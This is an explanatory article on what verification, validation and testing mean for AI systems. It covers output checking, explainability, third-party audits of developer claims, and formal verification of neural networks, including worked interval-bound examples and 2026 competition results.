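# Verification of AI outputs in industry practice

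## Verification, validation and testing in engineering

People who build, buy and audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems often speak of verifying them, but they do not all mean the same thing. Software engineers have used the word more narrowly for decades, and Barry Boehm's *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* gave advice on it in 1979. Engineers *verify* a system by confirming, with evidence, that it meets its *specification*, an advance statement of what the system must or must not do. They *validate* it by confirming that it serves the need it was built for, which the specification may have missed. *Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with those expected, and it can provide evidence for either verification or validation.

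These terms depend on someone being able to state the correct behaviour in advance. For AI systems that learn from examples, people can usually state it only in part.

### Models and outputs

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. For example, a bank's programmer might write a rule to refuse any applicant whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. Anyone who doubts a refusal can find that rule in the code and redo the calculation.

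A trained *model* is also a program, but most of what it does depends on numbers, called weights, that no programmer chose. Developers choose the general form of the calculation, f(x, w), which produces an output from an input x and weights w. They also choose a measure of error and collect examples, each pairing an input x with a recorded answer y. A training procedure then looks for weights that make the average error between f(x, w) and y small across all the examples. In a common version, it runs the model on one example at a time, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The computer follows the resulting rule exactly, but no one wrote that rule, and a large model has far too many weights for a person to work out the rule by reading them.

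An *output* is whatever a model returns for one input, such as a number, a label or a paragraph of text.

A bank uses a model to score loan applicants. The model takes one applicant's income, existing debts, missed payments and years in her present job, and returns 0.18, an estimated 18 per cent chance that she will not repay. The bank refuses everyone who scores above 0.15, so it refuses her. The bank derives this decision from the model's output, the number 0.18, using a cut-off that people wrote down.

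A company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model, which is trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write. An employee asks how much leave she can take after adopting a child. A search program finds three passages in the company's personnel documents, and the software passes them to the model along with her question. The model's output is a sentence saying that she can take sixteen weeks on full pay. If she asks again, she may get a different sentence, because such systems often choose their words partly at random.

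### Boehm's two questions and the official definitions

Boehm summarized the difference between verification and validation in two questions in a 1984 paper, cited in GlobalSpec's extract from the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" Suppose a bank's specification calls for a model that estimates the chance of a missed payment within twelve months, and tests confirm that the developers have built one. If the bank lends for five years and most of its losses come in the third, the model passes verification but fails validation. According to a note in the systems and software engineering vocabulary published jointly by ISO, IEC and IEEE (ISO, 2017), a system can meet its stated requirements and still be unsuitable for the people who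 operate it.

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines verification as "Confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled." The definition appears under *identity verification*, an entry that also covers plain "verification". NIST takes it from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. ISO replaced that edition in May 2026 with *Quality management* (2026) and modified some of the definitions, so the sentence is best cited as NIST's. It is also the first sense of "verification" in the joint ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary, which traces it to four other standards.

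NIST's *validation* defines the term in nearly the same words as verification, but the evidence must concern the "requirements for a specific intended use or application". Another definition in the same entry refers to a stakeholder's "true needs and expectations". The two activities also tend to involve different people. *Verification (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, reproduces a Project Management Institute definition that describes verification as often an internal process. The matching definition in SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* describes validation as often involving acceptance by outside customers.

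Validation can begin before a product is finished. In its software engineering handbook, NASA validates the requirements to check that they define the right behaviours, and wants them settled before the main development work starts. The ISO (2023) life-cycle standard lists verification and validation as separate processes, with the system's transition into operation between them.

Formal definitions separate verification from validation less clearly than Boehm's questions do. Boehm's own 1984 paper, as reproduced in lecture slides from UC Irvine, defines verification as determining whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase, and validation as evaluating the software at the end of development for compliance with the software requirements. Both compare a product with requirements and differ mostly in timing. NIST's glossary contains a definition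 of validation from the International Council on Systems Engineering that likewise covers only whether a system satisfies specified requirements, which is close to what ISO calls verification. A buyer who reads that a supplier has "validated" a system therefore has to ask what the supplier compared it with, because the word doesn't show whether anyone looked beyond the written requirements.

### Tests, inspections and proofs

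The definition of verification requires objective evidence but does not prescribe a method. A note that NIST quotes from the 2015 edition of the life-cycle standard lists the usual methods as inspection, analysis, demonstration and test. NIST's *Verification*, an entry in a forensic science lexicon, takes the same definition from a 2025 standard, where the methods include alternative calculations, comparison of a new design with a similar proven one, and review of documents before they are issued.

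The bank's hand-written debt rule shows how these differ. A colleague can inspect the code and find the 40 per cent limit. A tester can run the program on fifty made-up applicants, some just under the limit and some just over, and check each result against the rule. An analyst can reason about the code and prove that it refuses every applicant above the limit, whatever their income or debt. All three have verified the requirement in the standard's sense, though the tester has evidence about only fifty inputs and the analyst has evidence about every possible input.

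Usage of "verification" has also been inconsistent. Squoring, a software vendor, lists "formal proof of program correctness" as one sense of the term and attributes it to the joint ISO, IEC and IEEE vocabulary, but the 2017 entry contains no such sense. NIST's entry includes a definition, adapted from that vocabulary, under which verification is a test "to prove" that a system meets all its specified requirements. Testing a system on fifty applicants cannot prove that in the mathematical sense. The broad definition avoids both mistakes, but it lets someone report that a system is verified without disclosing how strong the evidence is.

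ISO is extending the scheme to AI. Part 3 of ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a technical specification on testing AI systems, covers their verification and validation by "formal methods, simulation and evaluation", again combining proof with other kinds of evidence. ISO listed the document as under publication with an edition date of October 2025, but a second draft with the same scope, ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), followed. Part 2 of the same series (2025) maps established software-testing processes onto the verification and validation stages of an AI system's life cycle.

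### Why learned models fit the scheme badly

*Requirements Validation*, a teaching checklist from San José State University, illustrates what engineers want from a set of requirements. Among other things, the requirements should be complete (they describe all the important scenarios), unambiguous (they define exactly one system) and verifiable (someone can demonstrate that the system meets them). The 40 per cent rule easily meets these criteria. A learned model rarely comes with requirements that do, because developers turn to learning when they cannot write the rule down. They have a collection of examples and a handful of constraints, and for much of the model's behaviour the examples are the only specification.

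More than one system can fit the same set of examples. In a toy version of the loan model, the input is the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions and the output is "will repay" or "will not repay". There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of answers, and a bank with 50,000 past loans has recorded outcomes for fewer than 5 per cent of them. The examples don't specify an output for the remaining 998,576 or more, so two models can agree on every past loan and disagree on all the remaining combinations. Which model training produces depends on the form of the calculation and the details of the training procedure, and nobody listed those as requirements.

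The examples can also be a poor record of what people need. The bank knows how a loan turned out only if it granted one, so its records leave out everyone it turned away. A language model's training text includes statements that were false when people wrote them. A model that reproduces such examples perfectly will also reproduce their gaps and errors, and comparing it with the same examples cannot reveal them. In Boehm's terms, the model passes verification against the examples but fails validation because the examples are flawed.

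When people do manage to write requirements for a model, they may express them as a success rate, such as "The model must be right in 95 per cent of cases". This is a good requirement, and testers can gather evidence that a model meets it. But a model that meets it exactly will make about 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases, even though its makers have properly verified it. Verifying the system in this sense does not show whether the output a particular customer receives is correct.

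Ordinary software also has incomplete specifications, which is why universities teach checklists and NASA validates its requirements. The gaps are easier to manage in ordinary software because, when the specification doesn't cover some unusual applicant, an engineer can usually read the code and work out what the program will do. With a large learned model, the engineer can run the applicant's data through it and see the result, but can't read the weights as they would read code.

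### The "validation set"

Machine-learning developers use the word "validation" in a different sense, which misleads newcomers. They commonly divide their examples into three groups. With 50,000 past loans, they might put 40,000 into a training set, 5,000 into a validation set and 5,000 into a test set. They train several versions of the model on the training set, with different settings, and choose one by comparing them on the validation set. They then run the chosen version on the test set, which they have not used before, to estimate how it will do on new cases.

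The validation set is thus used to choose between versions of a model. It cannot show whether the bank needed this kind of model, because it comes from the same records as the training set and shares their limits. If those records cover only one-year loans, so does the validation set. The best version's score on it is also slightly inflated, because part of that version's lead is due to luck, which is why a separate test set is needed. Running the model on the test set is testing in the engineer's sense, and it counts as evidence for verification if somebody fixed the required score in advance. A supplier who reports 98 per cent accuracy "on validation data" has reported neither verification nor validation as ISO and NIST define them.

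### What a specification could contain in the two cases

The bank can specify many requirements for its scoring model. It can list the inputs the model may use and forbid others. It can require the model to return a number between 0 and 1 within a second. If two applicants differ only in their debts, it can require that the one who owes more never receives the lower risk score. It can also require scores to match outcomes across groups of applicants, so that about one in ten of those who score close to 0.10 fail to repay. Statisticians call a model with this property calibrated.

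The bank cannot specify the right score for the applicant it refused, because there is no true value to compare her score with. If it had lent to her, neither repayment nor default would have shown that 0.18 was wrong, since an 18 per cent risk is compatible with both. Because it did not lend to her, there will be no outcome at all. The lack of outcomes also weakens the calibration requirement for refused applicants, because under its present cut-off the bank collects no repayment records for anyone who scores above 0.15. A reviewer can still establish that her data were accurate, that the model returned 0.18 and that the bank applied its cut-off.

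The company can require the assistant to base every answer on the supplied passages, name the passage it used, say when the documents contain no answer, and never disclose another employee's file. The personnel department can add a few hundred test questions with approved answers, but it cannot supply an approved answer for every question in every wording that staff may type. If it could, the company could use a lookup table instead of a model. Deciding whether an answer is based on the passages also takes judgement. If a passage grants sixteen weeks of leave, ten of them on full pay, then "sixteen weeks on full pay" is wrong even though the figure comes from the passage.

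An employee with the passage open can settle that point in a minute, but nobody can do the same for the loan score. However, suppose the company raised the allowance to twenty weeks last month and no one updated the file. An assistant that answers "sixteen weeks, ten of them on full pay" and cites the passage will meet every requirement on the list, and the employee will plan her leave around the wrong number.

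## What people in the AI industry mean by verification

Suppose the company with the leave assistant announces that it has "verified" the assistant. It might mean that someone compared the assistant's answers with the current leave policy, or that someone worked out how the assistant arrived at them. It might also mean that the assistant met its written requirements in tests, or that an outside firm confirmed the supplier's claims about it. All four uses are current, and nobody appears to have counted how common each one is, so there are no grounds for calling any of them standard. NIST compiled its glossary of AI terms to show readers how many meanings were in use, rather than to settle on one meaning for each term.

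### Four questions

Programmers who work with AI use "verify" for *output checking*, which means establishing whether a particular output is correct, whatever process produced it. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to give the assistant a way to check its work, such as a set of tests or a comparison between a screenshot and a design, that returns a result the assistant can read. The assistant writes code, runs the check and tries again until the check passes. For longer unattended jobs, Anthropic recommends a reviewer, a second instance of the model that receives the changed code and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the change. According to an Anthropic course, starting fresh in this way is meant to keep the assumptions that produced the code from influencing the verdict. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report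 some even when the work is sound, so the gaps it reports are weaker evidence than a failed test.

Researchers in explainable AI also use the word "verification". They want an *explanation*, an account of why a model produced an output, so they can judge whether the model works as it should. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) lists "verification of the system" first among its reasons for wanting explanations.

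Other researchers keep the engineering sense. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, defines verification as providing justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification. Its glossary notes that other definitions in use are not equivalent, and does not claim that its own are better. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a way to turn the Act's legal requirements into concrete checks. It divides verification into controls and testing, either of which assessors can apply at any stage of a system's life.

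The fourth use of "verification" refers to checking what developers say about their systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims about the most capable models. They also want auditors to evaluate the company's practices against outside standards. A company could pass the first check and fail the second if, for example, it truthfully says that it tested a model for two days before release, since two days may be far too short. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was launching the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote outside audits. Governments may want to check one another in a similar way, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys methods they could use.

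| Question | What someone examines | Evidence that settles it | Example of the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this output right? | One output | A comparison with a correct answer or a reliable source, or a test of the result | Anthropic, on checking code |
| Why did the model produce it? | The process that led from the input to the output | An explanation that describes the process that actually took place | Samek and colleagues, on reasons for explainable AI |
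| Does the system meet its specification? | The system and its written requirements | Tests, inspections or proofs for each requirement | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |
| Is the developer's claim about it true? | A statement about a system or a company | Records, access or measurements that do not depend on the developer's word | Brundage and colleagues, on outside audits |

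One piece of work can address several of these questions. In *Understanding and Verifying Your AI Models*, a talk for the software company MathWorks, Garcia (2023) checks a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays in three ways. He measures its accuracy on images set aside for testing, uses an explanation method to highlight the regions of an image that contributed most to a prediction, and runs a program that tries to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter the result. He presents all three as part of a workflow for verifying and validating AI, but the software returns the result "verified" only for the proof. A buyer who hears that such a model has been through verification could reasonably take that to mean any of the three.

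### How explanation came to count as verification

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the link between explanation and verification to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s. These programs imitated specialists in fields such as medicine and geology by applying written rules, and they could list the rules they had used to reach a conclusion. Developers wanted these lists for testing, and users wanted a reason to trust the advice, but the lists were often too complicated for the developers and meant little to the users. According to the paper, the same division exists now, with developers wanting to verify how a system works and users wanting assurance that they can trust its outputs. Developers also have less to inspect, because a *neural network*, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, applies no readable rules.

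Samek and colleagues gave four reasons for wanting explanations from such models: to verify a system, to improve it by finding its weaknesses, to learn from patterns it has found that humans missed, and to comply with laws that give people a right to know why a system decided against them.

Samek and colleagues illustrate verification with a model that predicted patients' risk of dying of pneumonia. It had learned that patients with asthma and heart problems were less likely to die than healthy people. The pattern was in the data because doctors had kept most of those patients under strict supervision, which protected them. A hospital that used the scores to decide on treatment would have given less care to people who needed extra, and more patients would have died. Samek and colleagues argue that a doctor who could see what the model had learned would have spotted the mistake at once.

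This is a strong case for explanation, but in Boehm's terms the doctor would have been validating the model rather than verifying it. The model's training examples recorded which patients died under the care they had received, and the model reproduced that record, but it failed to meet the need for a guide to treatment. Samek and colleagues call both kinds of check "verification".

They also use the word loosely when describing how much one explanation can establish. In one of their illustrations, a model correctly labels a photograph as a rooster, and a *heatmap*, a picture that shows how much each pixel mattered to the prediction, highlights the bird's red comb and wattle. The caption says the heatmap lets someone verify that the system works as intended, which is a claim about the whole system based on one photograph. The viewer also has to assume that the model is intended to recognize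 roosters by their combs and not, for example, by the farmyard behind them.

Preece and colleagues, at Cardiff University and IBM, tried to match types of AI explanation to the engineering terms. They linked verification to *transparent* methods, which draw on a model's inner workings, because verification is about whether the system was built right. They linked validation to *post-hoc* methods, which account for an output after the fact, for example by showing similar cases from the training data. On this view, developers and theorists care more about verification, and users and ethicists care more about validation. They admitted that this risked overgeneralizing. For example, someone who inspected what the pneumonia model had learned would be using a transparent method but would discover a validation failure.

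They also proposed a single explanation in three layers, so that different people could each take what they needed from it:

- **Traceability** ties the explanation to the model's internal states, to show that the system "did the thing right". For a wildlife camera that reports a gorilla, this could be a map of the pixels that mattered most.
- **Justification** relates those pixels to things people recognize, to show that the system "did the right thing". Labels would confirm that the important pixels show features of a gorilla.
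- **Assurance** refers to the policies that the system has to respect, to show that it "does the right thing" more generally. Here the camera's owner would see pictures of humans that the model had not mistaken for gorillas.

Preece and colleagues proposed the layers but did not report testing them. The assurance layer does more than explain why the model output "gorilla" this time. Its pictures of humans are test results, and they could persuade someone who had never seen the pixel map. So even in a scheme designed around explanation, part of the evidence for trusting the system comes from running it on other inputs.

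### What practitioners say about explanation

For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 16 people and excluded two doctoral students with too little industry experience. The remaining 14 worked for 11 companies, nine of them German, one Nigerian and one Swiss. They had three to ten years' experience. Nine worked for suppliers of AI systems and four in the car industry.

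The researchers sorted the interviewees' definitions of explainability into four groups. Some interviewees connected it with transparency and trust. Others connected it with understanding how a system reaches its decisions, which three of them said could help developers with debugging. A third group described it as insight into the model, such as the effect of particular features or data, and one interviewee defined it in terms of safety and avoiding bias against people. Those who explained models to technical colleagues often used SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output.

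They found it harder to explain models to anyone else. Ten of the 14 reported difficulty communicating with non-technical people, and seven complained that there were no standard approaches. Seven also said that making a model easier to explain could make it less accurate.

Habiba and colleagues write in their introduction that explanations serve to "verify and validate actions taken". The definitions they quote from interviewees are about trust, understanding, debugging and bias, and none uses the word "verification". The study shows what these practitioners want from explanations, but not that they call explaining a model "verification". The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals, so the figures can't show how common these views are in the industry.

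### Writers who keep the terms apart

Computer scientists sometimes use "verify" in a stricter sense, to mean proving or disproving that a system has a property stated in advance. For example, if a bank requires that more debt never lower a risk score, a program would try to prove that the requirement always holds or find a pair of applicants for whom it doesn't.

With tools that make a system transparent, the requirement can come after the inspection. A person studies something like the source code or a picture of which inputs matter, and may notice a property that nobody had thought to state. Before anyone saw what the pneumonia model had learned, it would have been odd to write a requirement that asthma must not lower a patient's predicted risk. Once a doctor has noticed the problem, a developer can write that requirement and try to prove that a new model meets it.

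Transparency and proof are therefore closely related, and some tools provide both. In many programming languages, a programmer declares a value's type, such as number or text. The declaration lets the computer rule out a class of errors before the program runs and shows a human reader what the value is for.

The AI safety glossary entry *What is the difference between verifiability, interpretability, transparency, and explainability?* defines a model as verifiable to the extent that people can check whether claims about it are true. Verifiability is therefore mostly about what humans tell other humans, while interpretability, transparency and explainability are about humans understanding models. Work on verifiability can include making outputs easier to check, auditing developers' claims and proving that a system follows its requirements. This work covers all the questions in the table except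 why a model produced an output.

Project VAIL's industry blog series, *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, uses "verifiability" more narrowly to mean being able to prove that a process was authentic, for example that an output came from the model the provider claims to have run. A bank that has thoroughly tested a supplier's scoring model has good reason to want such a proof, because its tests don't apply if the supplier later switches to a cheaper model. The supplier could prove that the score of 0.18 came from the agreed model without revealing why the model returned it or whether it was reasonable. The series treats explainability and accuracy as separate subjects. Project VAIL began it because people were using several related terms without making clear what they meant.

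### Systems that somebody else controls

In the short talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager (2025) distinguishes two kinds of verification by who controls the system. Computer scientists usually verify a system that they control and can examine freely, which Trager compares to asking it, "What were you doing last night?" In the other kind, somebody else runs the system and tries to convince the verifier that it has certain properties. The verifier then faces the same technical problems and must also decide how far to believe what the other party shows.

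A bank that builds its own scoring model can test it on any applicant, study its weights and go through the training records, while a bank that buys scores over the internet sees only the scores. The second bank can test whether the scores match the supplier's promises for the applicants it sends, but it can't tell from the scores alone which records the supplier trained the model on, or whether the supplier's test report describes the same version. Both banks may be asking whether the model meets a specification, but the second also depends on the supplier's honesty.

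Trager wants this second kind of verification mainly for a strategic reason. If researchers find a way to make AI systems safer at every level of performance, competing developers may use the improvement to gain performance instead, for instance by testing for less time and releasing sooner, which would leave the world little safer than before. Each developer might hold back if it could be sure that the others were doing the same, but that requires a way to check systems it doesn't control. Trager illustrated the argument with a diagram but offered no data on how developers behave.

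Checking a party that may want to deceive the verifier is much harder than checking a cooperative one. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They think that level is not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

### Three hard cases

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. A 2016 Foretellix blog post about verifying learned systems discussed a system that names the species of wild birds in photographs and explains its answers. It might say that a bird is a Laysan albatross because it has a large wingspan, a hooked yellow beak and a white belly. As Foretellix understood it, a separate model had learned to write these explanations from people's descriptions of birds, so the model that named the species might have relied on the water in the background instead.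 Someone who checked both the answer and the explanation would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, they would have to try a photograph of an albatross on land or get an explanation from the model that named the bird.

In *The Gold in Bias*, a framework for verifying AI systems, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) use the term *internal validity* for what the bird model may lack. A model has internal validity to the extent that its behaviour results from the intended design and not from a confounding factor, such as a background that happens to appear with the right answer. They treat *external validity*, whether a model's performance holds up outside its training and test conditions, as separate and needing its own evidence. The bird model could score well on a test set full of albatrosses at sea and still lack both.

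In the opposite case, the answer is wrong but the reason is plausible. The leave assistant answers "sixteen weeks on full pay", but the passage it cites grants sixteen weeks with only ten on full pay. A tool that shows which words influenced the answer highlights "sixteen weeks" and "full pay" in that passage, and it may be right about their influence even though the answer is wrong. The citation at least tells the employee where to look, but Project VAIL warns that models also cite works that don't exist and attribute claims to real sources that don't contain them. Because these citations look plausible, people often discover the errors only through careful manual checking.

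A model can also provably meet a bad specification. Suppose that one in ten of the bank's past borrowers failed to repay, and that a supplier delivers a model that ignores the application and returns 0.10 for everyone. An analyst can easily prove that the output is always between 0 and 1, and that an applicant with more debt never gets a lower score than one with less, since all scores are equal. The model uses no forbidden inputs. It is also calibrated on the bank's records, because one in ten of the borrowers who score 0.10 did fail to repay. The supplier can truthfully claim that its model meets all these requirements.

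The model is still useless. Its score is always below the bank's cut-off of 0.15, so the bank would lend to every applicant. The bank forgot to require that the scores distinguish applicants who are likely to repay from those who aren't. An explanation would reveal this gap immediately by showing that nothing in the application made any difference. A glance at a list of scores would also reveal it.

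### Whether explanation deserves the name

There is a good argument that examining how a model reaches its outputs counts as verification. Verification in the official sense can rest on inspection as well as testing, and some requirements are about the model's process. For example, a bank may forbid its model to consider an applicant's neighbourhood, and a company may require its assistant to base answers on supplied documents. A correct answer does not show that the model followed either rule. When an applicant is refused a loan, there is no correct score to compare hers with, so a reviewer has to rely heavily on evidence about how the model produced it.

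Engineers who verify software also want a substitute for the readable code that a learned model lacks. The Foretellix post expresses the hope that explanations could partly fill this gap, and suggests that even explanations unrelated to the model's real reasons might help with checking and debugging. *Interpretability requirements*, part of the University of York's guidance on assurance, makes the more modest claim that being able to explain a model's decisions will "aid verification" and help people find the causes of its weaknesses.

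However, an explanation does not by itself provide a yes-or-no result. Someone still has to compare it with a requirement, and it may not be faithful to what the model did. Preece and colleagues, who were sympathetic to explanation, cautioned that many methods for highlighting the important parts of an input are unstable or unreliable. They also pointed out that a convincing explanation can confirm what the viewer already believes, unless the viewer also sees contrasting cases. A manager who hears that the company has verified an answer will probably assume it is correct, but an explanation can't guarantee that.

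The objections are stronger when people use "verification" for the explanation alone. Like a code inspection, an explanation can be evidence for verification if there is a requirement about how the model works and good reason to think the explanation would reveal a breach. If the bank only has a list of the inputs that raised an applicant's score, it can say it has explained the score. To say it has verified that the model ignores her neighbourhood, it would also have to show that the list would be different if the model had used her neighbourhood.

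## How formal verification and testing differ

Suppose the bank wants to show that its model ignores an applicant's neighbourhood. It can test this by changing the neighbourhood in a few hundred past applications and checking whether any score changes. It can also try *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set. Here the property is that changing the neighbourhood never changes the score, whatever else the application contains.

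As with the bank's debt rule, a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers the whole set. One failed test refutes a claim about all inputs, but passed tests establish it only if they include every input. A computer can test every input to the toy loan model, because its twenty yes-or-no questions have only 1,048,576 combinations of answers. Most models have too many possible inputs for this. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^784 forms, a number with 1,889 digits.

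*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defines testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving a convincing argument that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions. If tests find ten inputs that make a model fail, they show that at least ten such inputs exist. They can't show that there are no others, which an engineer would need to know to call the model secure. This gap matters most when someone is trying to make the model fail. A model that withstands one quick method of attack may still fall to a slower one, because attackers can send inputs that the testers never used.

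Other writers count tests as a kind of verification. *Verification of the learned model*, University of York guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, divides the work into three activities. Developers first turn the requirements into tests and mathematical properties. In "test-based verification" they run the tests and compare the outputs with predefined results, and in "formal verification" they prove the properties or find inputs that violate them. The guidance lets a team adopt either approach, so the team may call a model verified based on tests alone, whereas Goodfellow and Papernot would say the model had only been tested.

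### A network small enough to check by hand

Many neural networks combine weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Here is a very small one, with two inputs that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose the specification says that y is never more than 0.3. A tester picks inputs and runs the network. With x1 = 0.45 and x2 = 0.52, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.07, so y = 0.07. Even if she runs a hundred such tests and every value is below 0.3, infinitely many inputs remain untested.

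A simple verifier uses a method called interval bounds to follow the whole range of inputs through the network. The difference x1 − x2 must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first term lies between 0 and 0.2, as does the second. Adding the two upper limits shows that y is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification, because the method allows both terms to reach 0.2 at once, which would require x1 to be both larger and smaller than x2.

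Splitting the problem into cases removes this error. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 0.2. If x2 is larger, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 0.2. In both cases y is at most 0.2, which proves the specification.

A computer can get the same result without detecting the contradiction. It splits each input's range in half and applies interval bounds to each of the four resulting squares. When both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.5, each term is at most 0.1, so y is at most 0.2. When x1 is in the lower half and x2 in the upper half, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 0.2, so y is again at most 0.2. The other two squares have the same bound by symmetry.

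Now suppose the specification requires y to be at most 0.19. y exceeds this limit only when the inputs are more than 0.19 apart. On a plot of the two inputs, these points form two triangles in opposite corners of the square. Each has two sides of length 0.01, so their combined area is 0.0001, or 0.25 per cent of the square's area of 0.04. The probability that 100 random tests all miss the triangles is 0.9975^100, or about 78 per cent. A tester would need about 1,200 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure.

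A better tester would try the corners and refute the claim with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4. This is practical with only four corners, but a network with 784 inputs has 2^784, so testers use search methods that change an input step by step to make a failure more likely. Many verifiers start with such a search. If it finds a *counterexample*, an input that violates the property, the property does not hold and the verifier doesn't need to attempt a proof.

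### Robustness and other properties

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of a property for a verifier. A precondition specifies which inputs the property covers, and a postcondition specifies what must be true of the output. In the paper's example, the precondition is that both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the postcondition is that the output y is at most 0.3.

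The property that researchers have studied most is *local robustness*, which says that small changes to one particular input don't change the model's answer. For an input a and a largest allowed change ε, it reads:

for every x, if |x_i − a_i| ≤ ε for each i, then class(x) = class(a)

Here i indexes the parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and class(x) is the label the model gives x. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each pixel may become one step lighter or darker on the usual scale of 256 shades. The proof has to cover every combination of these changes.

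The formula doesn't include the correct label, so if a model mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, an analyst may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake for every slightly altered version of the photograph. The proof also covers only inputs close to one original input. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that nobody can list all the future inputs around which a model ought to be robust, and they called the choice of which nearby inputs to cover somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep ε small so that people agree every altered image still shows the same thing, but a photograph taken in fog can still show a stop sign and may differ from the original by far more than ε. Ashmore and colleagues similarly argue that, for cars, robustness to image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to weather.

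Other properties cover larger sets of inputs. The bank's rule that more debt must never lower a risk score is an example of *monotonicity*. An analyst could try to prove that the rule holds for every pair of applicants within stated ranges of income and debt.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as true is true. A sound verifier can still be *incomplete*, meaning that it sometimes fails to prove a true property. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Given the claim that y is at most 0.3, a verifier that uses only these bounds has to return "unknown", which doesn't mean the claim is false. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

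Complete methods can take a very long time. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0, so a network with 300 of them may have up to 2^300 cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Clever methods avoid checking most of them, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but not complete.

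The best incomplete methods give much tighter bounds than interval methods because they bound each ReLU from above with a sloping line instead of a constant. In the two-input network, let z be x1 − x2. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 0.2)/2 and ReLU(−z) is at most (−z + 0.2)/2. The z cancels when these bounds are added, leaving 0.2, which proves the specification without any splitting. On bigger networks, the sloping lines may still be too loose to prove the specification. A complete verifier then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller parts and computes new bounds for each.

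### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July. Eleven teams submitted tools by the deadline, up from eight in the previous edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for proving a true property or finding a counterexample to a false one, earned nothing for running out of time or returning "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong verdict.

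The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on seven of the 24 problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Rules about which turn to advise | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Filters for sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
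| Settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted settings break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 69 |
| Database and video-streaming components | 33,000 to 37 million | Bounded errors, monotonicity | 194 | 0 | 194 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 200 |
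| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 45 |

Verifiers have become much faster, as results on the aircraft networks show. When researchers first checked these properties, a single problem took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The sentence filters show why a refutation needs interpreting. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small classifier then assigns it to one of two classes. One classifier should recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the developers produced several reworded versions and drew the smallest box that contained all of their lists. The classifier must assign every point in the box to the same class, and this property failed for 662 of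 the 1,080 boxes, even though the developers had trained the classifiers to resist such changes. But each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that would produce it. The proofs also cover only the classifier, not the language model that produces its input.

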